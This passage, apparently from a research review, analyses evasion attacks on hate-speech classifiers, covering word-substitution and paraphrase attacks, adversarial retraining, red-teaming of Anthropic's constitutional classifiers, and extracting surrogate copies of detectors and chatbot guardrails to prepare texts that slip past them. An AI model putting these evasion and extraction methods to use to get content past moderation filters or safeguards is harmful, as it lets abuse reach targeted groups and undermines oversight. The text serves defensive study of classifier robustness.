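| TextFooler | 0.966 × 73.3% = 0.71 | 0.974 × 92.6% = 0.90 | 0.975 × 85.7% = 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.824 × 34.8% = 0.29 | 0.939 × 44.4% = 0.42 | 0.833 × 39.1% = 0.33 |
| TextFooler, restricted | 0.852 × 95.4% = 0.81 | 0.955 × 96.2% = 0.92 | 0.952 × 100% = 0.95 |

Against Perspective, TextBugger now does as well as TextFooler. The restricted version of TextFooler does better than the original on all three detectors, although its raw success rate is lower. The names of identity groups strongly influence the detectors' scores. When Shen and colleagues measured the influence of individual words, "gay" ranked first for all three. A program that selects the change with the largest drop in score will therefore often replace the group's name, and the sentence is then no longer hate speech against that group. If the program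 isn't allowed to change the name, it usually finds another change that gets the text past the detector and keeps the target.

The search also tends to select rewordings that have lost their harmful meaning. The paraphrase attack used 11 to 19 queries per text on average, which suggests that it tried many versions before one passed. Harmless versions are the most likely to pass because the detector works reasonably well, so an attack that stops at the first version to pass will often stop at a harmless one. Allowing more attempts raises the raw success rate and makes it more important to check that the versions that passed are still harmful.

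Automatic measures of similarity are a poor substitute for human judgement. Against Perspective, PWWS scored highest on a measure that counts matching words (0.936 out of 1), but it had a smaller share of texts that stayed as hateful as the originals than any other method except paraphrase. Replacing one noun in a long sentence barely changes the word-matching score, even if that noun was the target of the insult.

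The human check also has a weakness, because it counts a reworded text as a failed attack if the text is still hateful but now targets a different group. That makes sense for measuring whether attackers can get a particular message through. But a platform that wants to keep out all hate speech would count such a text as one the classifier missed, so the corrected rates are too low for its purposes.

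### The 2026 replication

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attacks with the original code, first on the original 120 texts, then on a fresh sample of 120 from the same collection, and finally on 120 new texts written by language models. It tested omni-Moderation because OpenAI had by then replaced the old version of Moderation with it.

On the original texts, the results for Perspective and TweetHate were almost the same as before. TextFooler again reached 0.966 on Perspective and 0.975 on TweetHate, and most of the other rates differed by less than 0.01. Agreement on TweetHate is unsurprising because anyone can download the same model. Agreement on Perspective is more informative because Google could have changed the model after Shen and colleagues reported their findings, which Google acknowledged. If it did, the change had no visible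 effect on these attacks.

On the fresh sample, the success rates for Perspective and TweetHate were 0.062 lower on average. Becker and colleagues trace this to how the original study chose its texts. It selected texts that scored above 0.055 on Moderation, but during the attacks it counted a text as flagged only if it scored above 0.37. Six of the 120 texts were below 0.37 before any rewording. Also, only 83% of the sample came from jailbroken language models, instead of the expected 95%, and jailbroken models tend to write more openly hateful text.

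The six texts probably didn't inflate the published rates for Moderation directly, since those rates fit fractions of 114, which suggests that Shen and colleagues left the six out. But a lenient threshold on one detector could still have let in mild texts that were easier to get past the other two. Chance may also have contributed, since 0.062 of 120 texts is only seven or eight.

On the newly written texts, success rates against Perspective and TweetHate rose for some attacks and fell for others, by 0.04 to 0.05 on average. The labels for these texts are less reliable, because Becker and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini assign nearly all of them. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of a test sample.

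OpenAI's newer model resisted most of the attacks slightly better than the old one. The table compares the two on the original texts.

| Attack | Older Moderation | omni-Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.728 | 0.711 |
| TextBugger | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| PWWS | 0.903 | 0.860 |
| TextFooler | 0.974 | 0.991 |
| TextFooler, restricted | 0.955 | 0.825 |
| Paraphrase | 0.939 | 0.920 |

The success rate of the restricted version of TextFooler fell by 0.13. This is the clearest sign of progress, because nearly all of the texts that this version gets past the classifier are still hateful. The unrestricted version became slightly more successful but needed 310 queries per text instead of 222.

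Becker and colleagues suggest that unrestricted TextFooler often succeeded by changing the name of the targeted group, in which case omni-Moderation may have been right not to flag the result. Their annotations only partly support this. Of the ten texts they checked, three no longer targeted the same group, but all ten were still hateful.

Part of the improvement could also come from a stricter threshold. The researchers used 0.37 for both models, but the same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another. If omni-Moderation gives higher scores to all text, it will stop more attacks and also flag more harmless text. A comparison at equal false positive rates would settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

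The replication makes the correction for paraphrase less certain. Against Perspective, 3 of 10 paraphrases were equally hateful, close to the original study's 34.8%. Against TweetHate, 8 of 10 were, compared with 39.1% in the original study, which would raise the corrected success rate from 0.33 to about 0.71. Ten texts are too few to decide between the two figures. The studies therefore show that many of BLOOMZ-3B's paraphrases lose the hateful meaning, but not what share. Both used this small model, so they don't show how well a stronger one would do.

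The evidence on restricted TextFooler is firmer. In the replication, its corrected success rates on the original texts were between 0.82 and 0.86 for all three detectors, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 in the original study.

In the replication, TextFooler needed more than five minutes for each text because Perspective's free tier allows 60 requests a minute. Shen and colleagues, who evidently had a higher limit, needed 38 seconds. The attack sends hundreds of nearly identical queries, which are easy to notice, and Shen and colleagues recommend that operators watch for them. An attacker can avoid most of this exposure by testing rewordings on a copy of the detector first.

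### What the tested detectors learned from

These results are weak evidence about synthetic training data, because most of the classifiers were trained mainly on text that people wrote. TweetHate was trained on 13 collections of tweets, and the three classifiers in the ToxicTrap experiments were trained on online comments and tweets.

The makers of Perspective have not published a full list of its training data, but what they have released suggests that it was trained on text written by people. Jigsaw's *Research* page describes a public competition based on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* describes Perspective as built using crowdsourcing and large datasets of toxic conversations.

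Moderation is the uncertain case because Shen and colleagues list no training data for it, and Becker and colleagues list none for its successor. Either model may have been trained partly on synthetic text, so neither should be counted as an example of a classifier trained with or without it. The modest improvement from the old model to the new one also can't be credited to synthetic data.

HateBench tested detectors on texts written by language models. Six of the eight detectors in the wider comparison were known to have been trained on human-written text, and all six performed better overall on the machine-written texts than on human posts. TweetHate's F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.864 on the machine-written texts and 0.742 on posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. As a possible explanation, Shen and colleagues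 point to a plot of the texts by similarity, in which the human posts were more widely scattered and partly overlapped with the machine-written ones. Most of a language model's output might therefore resemble posts already in a varied human-written training set.

The wider scatter of the human posts also fits the concern that a classifier trained on synthetic text would miss wording that people use. The plot is only a rough guide, because it reduces many features to two dimensions. GPT-4's texts also lie further from the human posts in the plot than the other models' texts do, and the detectors did worse on GPT-4's texts. But much of that decline came from harmless texts with swearwords. Perspective correctly classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and only 46% of GPT-4's.

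## Whether synthetic training data makes rewording harder

Most of the attacks in the previous section targeted classifiers trained on human-written posts, so they don't show whether synthetic data would have made rewording harder. Synthetic data could make rewording harder in one way and easier in another, and both effects can occur in the same classifier.

Synthetic data could make rewording harder by covering kinds of toxic text that collected data lacks, such as insults without slurs. A classifier that has learned from many such insults can't rely on slurs alone, so an attacker gains less by leaving slurs out.

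Synthetic training data could make a toxicity classifier easier to evade by rewording. If the generated text is too uniform, the classifier may learn the generator's style and miss the same insults when people phrase them differently.

Testing on new text from the same generator can't reveal this problem, because the generator's wording patterns still predict the label in that text. Human-written test sets show the combined result of both effects. An evasion attack is a harder test because the attacker looks for the wording that the classifier handles worst.

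### Fine-tuning on ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on ToxiGen and tested them on three human-written datasets. Social Bias Frames contains social-media posts, and the Implicit Hate Corpus contains tweets that mostly avoid slurs. DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, so it is the closest of the three to an evasion test.

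The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
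| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on all three human-written sets, which supports the argument from coverage. The improvement on DynaHate is the most relevant to evasion, but it was large only for HateBERT. Even HateBERT would still rank about one pair in three in the wrong order.

The experiment did not include a classifier fine-tuned on the same number of additional human-written posts. It therefore shows that fine-tuning on ToxiGen improved the classifiers, but not that it improved them more than human-written posts would have.

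Hartvigsen and colleagues also compared statements generated by ordinary sampling with statements from ALICE, which steers the text towards HateBERT's mistakes. With equal amounts of data, training on the ALICE statements gave better results in four of the six comparisons on human-written text, but by no more than 0.03. On DynaHate, HateBERT scored higher after training on the ordinary statements (0.59 against 0.54). Combining the two kinds gave the best or joint best result in every comparison, although the combined set was also larger. Training on examples that exploit one classifier's weaknesses thus gave little extra help against text that people had written to fool a different classifier.

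### How the examples are generated

ToxiCraft tests whether generated text can replace most of the human-labelled data. Hui and colleagues took up to 200 labelled tweets from each of four collections and had GPT-4 generate about 1,000 more examples per collection. GPT-4 first listed the themes that made the tweets harmful. The program then randomly varied the tone, swearing, irony, country and year, and added text before or after the message. It rewrote the best results to fit other themes and added them to the examples used to generate more text.

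The simpler method in the table was to give GPT-4 some of the same tweets as examples and ask for more. The figures are a BERT classifier's F1 scores out of 100, averaged over harmful and harmless text.

| Collection | All human-labelled training tweets | 200 tweets and simple prompting | 200 tweets and ToxiCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hate speech (AHSD) | 86.0 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| 2020 US election (HTPO) | 74.0 | 59.2 | 70.3 |
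| Hate and offensive speech (HASOC) | 58.2 | 32.6 | 58.9 |
| Sexism (CMS) | 85.2 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

ToxiCraft matched or beat the full human-labelled set on three of the four collections, while simple prompting did far worse on all of them. With the same generator and number of seeds, the two methods' scores differed by 11 to 26 points. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the open model LLaMA3 8B as the generator, the score on AHSD fell from 89.0 to 62.5.

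The AHSD result may be too favourable because those tweets have been public since 2017, and Hui and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have seen them in training. They also use "robustness" to mean performance on other collections of tweets, and they did not attack any of the classifiers.

### Training on attacked text

Adversarial training tests resistance to rewording more directly. Developers run an attack on their own training posts, label the successful rewordings as toxic, and retrain the classifier with them included. These examples are altered human posts rather than newly generated text, but the results show how much a classifier can gain from training on machine-made variants.

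Bespalov and colleagues did this with the three classifiers they had attacked with ToxicTrap, then attacked the retrained versions.

| Classifier | Attacks used in retraining | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 72.2% | 19% |
| Tweets | ToxicTrap | 11.2% | 33% |
| Tweets | Five other attacks | 6.1% | 33% |
| Comments, toxic or not | None | 99.3% | 7% |
| Comments, toxic or not | ToxicTrap | 60.3% | 13% |
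| Comments, several labels | None | 98.8% | 7% |
| Comments, several labels | ToxicTrap | 71.7% | 12% |

The tweet classifier became much harder to fool. Successful attacks on it also had to change a third of the words instead of a fifth, so they were more likely to lose the insult. The comment classifiers improved much less. Attackers needed about twice as many queries, but most attacks still succeeded, even though retraining had used the same attack. Comments are usually longer than tweets, which may give an attacker more words to try changing.

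The version of the tweet classifier trained on five other attacks was not trained on any examples from ToxicTrap. However, ToxicTrap combines near-synonyms with character changes, and the five attacks between them use the same kinds of change. The result shows that protection carries over to a new combination of familiar changes, but not whether it extends to paraphrase, which none of the five attacks uses.

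This version also became worse at its ordinary task. Its F1 score fell from 0.730 to 0.685, while training on ToxicTrap alone left the score about the same. Bespalov and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of attacked examples.

### Cleaning up the attacked examples

Some altered texts are no longer toxic, and labelling them toxic trains the classifier on wrong labels. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) tried to filter out such texts. They ran 25 variants of six attacks against three classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts that evaded detection. In a sample of 200, annotators judged 88.5% to be toxic and 79.6% to be something a person could have written.

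The researchers removed duplicates, then texts with bad grammar, then texts that a model rated as unnatural. Finally, they kept only the texts that two models both judged toxic, which left 264,672. Annotators again checked a sample of 200 and judged 94.2% toxic and 86.0% natural.

The last step removed about 137,000 texts, but the annotators' samples suggest that only about 33,000 of these were harmless. The other 104,000 or so were toxic texts that at least one of the two models had failed to detect. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, but it suggests that the filter discarded many of the rewordings that are hardest for a model to detect.

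Zhu and colleagues then added the examples to the training data of a DistilBERT classifier for comments. They also made a version with harmless texts that the attack programs had altered until a classifier wrongly flagged them.

| Examples added to training | Altered toxic texts that passed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4% |
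| Toxic, unfiltered | 16.6% | 76.3% | 79.2% |
| Toxic, filtered | 14.6% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| Toxic and harmless, filtered | 12.7% | 65.5% | 81.9% |
| The same, with harmless texts repeated | 16.3% | 53.0% | 82.0% |

Filtering improved the success rate by only two percentage points. With a second classifier, Detoxify, it made no real difference (23.3% with filtering and 22.9% without).

After training on altered toxic text alone, the classifier also flagged many more altered harmless texts. It may have partly learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. Adding enough altered harmless text to the training data removed the problem and kept most of the protection. HaloGuard's harmless prompts on subjects close to forbidden ones serve much the same purpose.

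Zhu and colleagues describe the retrained classifiers as more robust "even against unseen attacks", but their results only weakly support this. The training and test examples came from the same 25 attack variants, and the researchers had prepared the test examples in advance against other classifiers. A real attacker would adapt to the retrained classifier, which is always a harder test. When Bespalov and colleagues adapted their attacks in this way, using the same type of model and the same source of comments, 60.3% succeeded, compared with 14.6% in the filtered TaeBench test. Some of this difference could be due to TaeBench's wider range of training attacks.

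### Constitutional Classifiers under red-teaming

The largest test of synthetic training against determined attackers comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues invited red-teamers to break their classifiers by finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the chatbot answer nearly all of a set of forbidden questions in detail. Nobody found one for the first prototype in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power.

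In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, a more practical revised version reduced the attack success rate from 86% without classifiers to 4.4%. It increased the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

Anthropic then let the public attack the revised system in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one by using a universal jailbreak. These results are more informative about unfamiliar wording than the automated test, because that test used machine-written prompts and could easily have missed weaknesses that people would find.

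In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported on a successor with a classifier that reads the chatbot's answer together with the user's question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computing, a classifier that needs little of it screens all conversations and passes only suspicious ones to one that needs more. The final system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the new question-and-answer classifier on everything, and it rarely flagged ordinary traffic. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, but later work has found ways past classifiers of this kind.

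These results show that a classifier trained largely on synthetic data can withstand thousands of hours of attack while keeping a low false positive rate. They rule out the strongest version of the uniformity argument, in which such a classifier would fail as soon as people wrote in their own words. They don't show that synthetic data is better than human-written data, because the comparison was with an unprotected chatbot. Much of the successor's improvement came from its design rather than its training text.

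The task also differs from detecting hate speech. Anthropic's red-teamers had to get detailed, correct technical answers out of a chatbot, and the classifiers could check both the question and the answer. Someone posting an insult on a forum only has to get one short text past the classifier.

### When the writer changes

ToxiGen's results suggest that synthetic training data may be too uniform. After fine-tuning, HateBERT scored 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set but only 0.66 to 0.71 on human-written text. ToxiGen excluded training statements that closely resembled the test statements, so near-copies don't explain the gap. HateBERT might have learned GPT-3's style, but the gap might also arise because the human-written collections cover other groups and subjects and their annotators used different definitions of toxicity.

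If style is responsible, readers can't easily see it. For 90.5% of the statements in ToxiGen's test set, most annotators thought a human had written them. A classifier trained on thousands of statements could still learn small regularities that no one would notice in a single sentence.

ToxiCraft gives more direct evidence because Hui and colleagues deliberately removed the variety from the synthetic text. Without the random settings for tone, swearing and so on, the classifier's score on AHSD, the collection that supplied the seeds, fell only from 89.0 to 85.2. On a different collection, HASOC, the score for classifiers trained on AHSD-based synthetic text fell from 67.3 to 49.5. A classifier trained on AHSD's human-written, human-labelled text scored 54.7 on HASOC, which is worse than with varied synthetic text but better than with uniform synthetic text. A developer who tested only on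 AHSD would have missed most of this difference.

The exact figures need some caution. A BERT classifier trained on HASOC's own human labels scored only 58.2 on HASOC, yet one trained on text derived from another collection scored 67.3. Hui and colleagues do not explain this surprising result.

Shen and colleagues tested existing detectors on text by different writers. The table gives F1 scores for the three detectors they later attacked.

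| Writer | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.824 |
| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.917 |
| Dolly2 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.787 |
| OPT | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.731 |
| People | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.742 |

Every language model was given the same prompts, yet Perspective's score fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's. Moderation's score fell by a similar amount. Changing the model that wrote the text was enough to make both detectors much less accurate, even though nobody had reworded the text to evade them.

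Despite this decline, the published scores imply that Perspective caught roughly 98% of GPT-4's hate speech, compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 wrote 321 hateful and 726 harmless texts in the study, and Perspective wrongly flagged 390 of the harmless ones, or about 54%. If it also caught 315 of the hateful texts, its F1 score would be 0.614 for hateful text and 0.629 for harmless text, which average to the published score of about 0.62.

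All of the decline thus came from false alarms. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, so the content had changed as well as the style. False alarms still matter for evasion because an operator who can't accept them has to raise the threshold, which lets more hateful text through, though the study doesn't show how much more.

TweetHate's score hardly changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variety of its training data may have helped. Becker and colleagues used their own thresholds in their 2026 replication and found a larger decline for TweetHate, from 0.909 to 0.746, while Perspective's score fell from 0.933 to 0.613. Both detectors again did worse on people's posts than on most of the machine-written texts.

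None of these detectors is known to have been trained mainly on synthetic data, so the results are only an analogy for a classifier trained on one generator's text and applied to text from another source. They do show that a detector's performance on one language model's output may not predict its performance on another's.

Developers may also find it harder to vary their generators. When Becker and colleagues repeated the original prompts, GPT-4 no longer produced any hate speech, and the newer OpenAI models GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced none either. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, produced 1,253 hateful texts from the same number of prompts. Developers without access to a helpful-only model may therefore have only a few open models to choose from.

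### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same toxicity classifier on human-written and on synthetic data and then run the same evasion attacks on both versions. ToxiCraft compares the two kinds of data but does not test any attacks. The adversarial-training studies attack their classifiers but use no text from a generator. Anthropic's red-teaming tested classifiers trained on synthetic data, but did not include one trained on human-written text for comparison.

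Comparing finished products can't supply the missing evidence, because they differ in much more than their training data. Zhu and colleagues tested several on the altered comments in TaeBench. Meta's Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the toxic comments, while NeMo Guardrails, which they ran with GPT-3.5, missed 8.9%. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60.3% of the altered harmless comments, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard. Much of the difference in missed comments could therefore reflect how readily each system flags any comment.

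The construction of TaeBench produced more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on ToxiGen as their toxicity filter. It caught only 56% of the toxic texts in a set of altered texts that people had labelled. Training on synthetic implicit hate had therefore not made it reliable against synonyms and misspellings, although a version trained without ToxiGen might have done even worse.

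After further training on about 2,600 altered texts with human labels, the classifier caught 93%. Its AUC rose much less, from 0.75 to 0.82. The classifier became somewhat better at telling toxic from harmless text, but much of the gain in detection came from flagging more text overall. ToxiCraft's pairs of classifiers would be a good starting point for the missing comparison, since each pair shares a base model and a test set.

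## Copying a classifier through its answers

An attacker who trains a surrogate, a private copy of the classifier, can test rewordings on it and send only the finished text to the real classifier. The benefit depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the real classifier, and especially on whether the two make the same mistakes.

### How an attacker trains a surrogate

A surrogate learns to reproduce the target's answers to the attacker's queries. Shen and colleagues write the training objective as a squared error. If xₖ is one of n texts, y′ₖ is the target's answer and H′(xₖ) is the surrogate's output, training looks for the surrogate that minimises

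L = (1/n) · Σₖ (H′(xₖ) − y′ₖ)²

Suppose the target scores a post 0.90 and the surrogate scores it 0.60. The post adds (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.09 to the sum, and training moves the surrogate's score towards 0.90. The attacker doesn't need to know whether the post is hateful, because the aim is to reproduce the target's answers, including the wrong ones.

The formula works with scores or with labels (1 for flagged, 0 for not flagged), but scores contain more information. At a threshold of 0.50, posts that score 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label 1, so training a surrogate on these two labels gives it no information that the first post is borderline.

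A simple classifier illustrates how much more an attacker can learn from scores than from labels. Suppose it gives every word a fixed weight, adds the weights and converts the total into a score s, so that the total is the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)). A text scores 0.90, which is 2.20 in log-odds. Without one of its words it scores 0.62, or 0.49 in log-odds, so that word has a weight of 1.71. Without a different word it scores 0.75, or 1.10 in log-odds, so that word has a weight of 1.10. The attacker can calculate that the text would score about 0.35 without either word, without sending that version. An attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from the same queries, because all three versions are flagged.

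If this classifier had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10,001 well-chosen queries with exact scores would be enough to copy it perfectly. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways and can't be copied this way. Their scores still show how far a text is from the threshold, which labels don't.

An attacker learns more from queries that resemble the target's training data, because they contain the words and phrases that the target learned to associate with harm or its absence. If the attacker sends recipes and weather reports instead, nearly every answer will be "not flagged", and a surrogate that flags nothing will fit the data. Shen and colleagues note that earlier extraction studies mostly gave the attacker texts like the training data and used a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

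*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of queries. The attacker can generate them without any real data, take them from an existing dataset, or choose each batch based on earlier answers. Attackers who adapt their queries this way need fewer of them, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

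### Copying three hate-speech detectors

Shen and colleagues tested extraction on Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation and TweetHate, the three detectors they had also attacked directly. They took all the hateful texts from their machine-written collection and the same number of harmless ones, 7,282 in total. They used a random 80%, about 5,800 texts, as queries and training data, and the rest as a test set.

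The researchers trained two surrogates for each detector, one from BERT and one from RoBERTa, which are small language models that anyone can download. They then ran TextFooler, their most successful word-replacement attack, on each surrogate and sent the altered texts to the real detector.

| Target | Surrogate built from | Agreement | Attack success on surrogate | Attack success on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
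| Perspective | RoBERTa | 0.955 | 0.992 | 0.471 |
| Perspective | BERT | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.378 |
| Moderation | RoBERTa | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.327 |
| Moderation | BERT | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.254 |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 0.955 | 0.966 | 0.496 |
| TweetHate | BERT | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.208 |

The surrogates agreed with their targets on 93% to 96% of the test texts. Half of these texts were hateful, so a surrogate that gave every text the same label would have agreed only about half the time. The surrogates also matched the human labels about as often as their targets did, which might be good enough for someone who wanted a free substitute for a paid moderation service.

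However, the test set closely resembled the training set. The researchers had generated three texts for each combination of prompt, identity group, language model and mode (normal or jailbroken). If all three remained after refusals and surplus harmless texts were removed, a random split would put at least one of the other two in the training set for 96% of test texts (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Agreement on posts from a real forum could be much lower.

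The surrogates were less useful for evasion. TextFooler succeeded on about 97% of the texts when it attacked the real detector directly, but only 21% to 50% of the texts prepared on a surrogate got past that detector. Even these lower rates may be too high, since the 120 attacked texts came from the same collection as the surrogates' training texts. Unless Shen and colleagues set them aside, about 96 of them were used to train the surrogates.

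The transfer rates also include texts that may no longer be hateful. The human check covered only the direct attacks. The texts prepared on the RoBERTa copy of Perspective had 19% of their words changed, compared with 12% in the direct attack, so they probably lost their meaning more often.

An attacker with many texts to post may still prefer the surrogate. A direct attack on Perspective took 329 queries per text, or about 340 per success. With the RoBERTa surrogate, the attacker sends about 5,800 queries once and then roughly two finished texts per success. After about 17 successes, the surrogate requires fewer queries overall. For Moderation and TweetHate, this takes between 25 and 30 successes. But the attacker can't choose which texts succeed, and on a real platform the failures would be flagged posts under the attacker's own accounts.

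Shen and colleagues also report that a surrogate makes preparing each text 13 to 21 times faster when the target is Perspective or Moderation, which an attacker has to query over the internet. TweetHate runs on the attacker's own computer, and the RoBERTa surrogate was slightly slower than attacking it directly (2.0 seconds against 1.8). These times leave out collecting the answers and training the surrogate.

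Surrogates got gradually worse with fewer queries. The RoBERTa copy of TweetHate had a transfer rate of 0.496 when trained on all 5,800 texts, 0.471 with 4,000, and 0.233 with 100. The BERT copy trained on all 5,800 texts did slightly worse than the RoBERTa copy trained on 100, with a rate of 0.208.

It is therefore unclear how much of the transfer came from extraction. Replacing many of the words in a hateful text will get it past some detectors even if the attacker knows nothing about them, so most of the 0.233 could be achievable without querying the target. An experiment could measure this baseline by preparing the same attack on a classifier that had never seen the target's answers.

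### Why high agreement allows only modest transfer

Agreement between the surrogate and the target is averaged over ordinary texts, most of which both models can easily classify as hateful or harmless. An attack instead tries hundreds of versions of a text and keeps one that the surrogate misclassifies. Even if the surrogate makes few mistakes on ordinary text, the attack searches for them, and the target may not make the same ones.

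The RoBERTa copy of Perspective agreed with it on 95.5% of the test texts. After the attack, the copy passed 99.2% of the reworded texts and Perspective passed 47.1%, so the two models agreed on fewer than half of them.

The attack also stops as soon as the surrogate's score falls below the threshold. Suppose both models score a text at 0.90 and the attacker replaces words until the surrogate's score is 0.48 (the figures are invented). The target weights the same words slightly differently, so its score may have fallen only to 0.60. It still flags the text, even though the two models responded in much the same way. Continuing until the surrogate's score was 0.20 would probably raise the transfer rate, but the additional changes would put more of the meaning at risk.

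The base model seems to matter too. For TweetHate, the RoBERTa surrogate's transfer rate was more than twice the BERT surrogate's, although their agreement differed by only 0.022. Shen and colleagues say the surrogates' architectures differed from the targets', but they list TweetHate as a RoBERTa model. Two classifiers built from the same base model start with the same associations between words, so a synonym that causes one to misclassify a text may well do the same to the other.

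This could matter for synthetic-data pipelines, because many of them fine-tune an open model. An attacker who knew or guessed the base model could start from the same one. No one has yet tested this on a classifier trained with synthetic data.

### The replication

Becker and colleagues repeated the extraction experiment in 2026. On the original collection, their surrogates' agreement with the targets was between 0.922 and 0.951, slightly lower than in the first experiment for five of the six surrogates. They suggest the original settings may have fitted the test set too closely, because there was no separate set for choosing the settings. On a new collection of machine-written texts, agreement was between 0.921 and 0.947.

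The table compares the transfer rates. For Moderation, the replication used OpenAI's newer omni-Moderation.

| Target | Surrogate built from | Original study | Replication, same 120 texts | Replication, fresh sample | Replication, newly written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.403 | 0.433 | 0.325 |
| Perspective | BERT | 0.378 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.350 |
| Moderation | RoBERTa | 0.327 | 0.274 | 0.297 | 0.402 |
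| Moderation | BERT | 0.254 | 0.221 | 0.246 | 0.321 |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 0.496 | 0.597 | 0.521 | 0.437 |
| TweetHate | BERT | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.210 | 0.185 |

Each column averages between 0.34 and 0.36, so the general level of transfer is well established for this kind of surrogate and text. Individual rates are less stable. The rate for the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate went from 0.496 to 0.597 on the same 120 texts, which shows how much the result can depend on a single training run.

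RoBERTa is the better surrogate for TweetHate in every column, while the better surrogate for Perspective varies. This supports the idea that sharing a base model with the target helps, though TweetHate is the only target known to share one with a surrogate.

Omni-Moderation resisted transfer slightly better than the old model on the original texts but worse on the newly written ones. Becker and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's update may have improved resistance on text like the original collection but not much on other text.

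An attacker with a surrogate can also compute its gradients, which show how each part of the text affects the score. Using gradients raised every transfer rate in the original study, but by no more than 0.045. Becker and colleagues also describe gradients as an advantage, although in their results gradients raised the transfer rate in 9 of 18 comparisons, left it unchanged in 4 and lowered it in 5. The highest transfer rate in either study was 0.639, for an attack that used gradients from the RoBERTa copy of TweetHate.

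### Reverse-engineering three chatbots

Yao and colleagues made a stronger claim in November 2025, reporting that they had reverse-engineered the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in fees, with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. They use "guardrail" to mean whatever keeps a chatbot's answers within its provider's rules.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, as their surrogate. In each round, the surrogate answered a batch of prompts and the commercial chatbot scored the answers. A reinforcement-learning program then adjusted the surrogate to raise its scores. The program also selected the prompts on which the surrogate and the chatbot differed most and had the surrogate write new prompts based on them. The researchers ran the attack separately on two collections, one of jailbreak prompts and one of prompt injections, which are instructions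 hidden in other text.

A multiple-choice test covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions was used to measure the surrogate's rule matching. A high score means that the surrogate and the chatbot express similar values, but doesn't show that they block the same texts. Scores were reported only for the trained surrogate. Llama's developers had already trained it to give acceptable answers to ethical questions, so it might have scored well before the attack began.

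A more direct test compares how toxic the answers to jailbreak prompts are. The table gives average scores from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Lower scores are safer. "Simple copying" is an existing extraction method that uses the same training on a fixed set of prompts.

| Chatbot | The chatbot itself | Surrogate from the new attack | Surrogate from simple copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.254 |
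| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.290 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.301 |

ChatGPT's surrogate had a toxicity score eight times as high as ChatGPT's. The new attack reduced the surrogate's score by 0.053 compared with simple copying, but left it 0.176 above ChatGPT's. For DeepSeek and Qwen3, the new attack was barely better than simple copying. By this measure, none of the surrogates came close to matching the original's protection.

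The attack looks more successful on other measures. When GPT-4o judged the answers to jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek's surrogate scored 0.480 and DeepSeek itself 0.450. The surrogates could also tell malicious prompts from benign ones. ChatGPT's surrogate caught 85% of the malicious prompts in the jailbreak test, and the published accuracy and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the benign ones. That makes it a usable filter, but the test measures how well it recognised malicious prompts, not how often it agreed with ChatGPT.

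The $85 figure comes from a separate analysis of "learning progress", which reached 1.0 after 600 rounds in one test on ChatGPT. The researchers define learning progress as the difference between the victim's toxicity and the untrained model's, divided by the difference between the surrogate's and the untrained model's. The fraction seems to be upside down, because a surrogate that had learned less would score higher. The low price is plausible, but it isn't clear how good the copy was.

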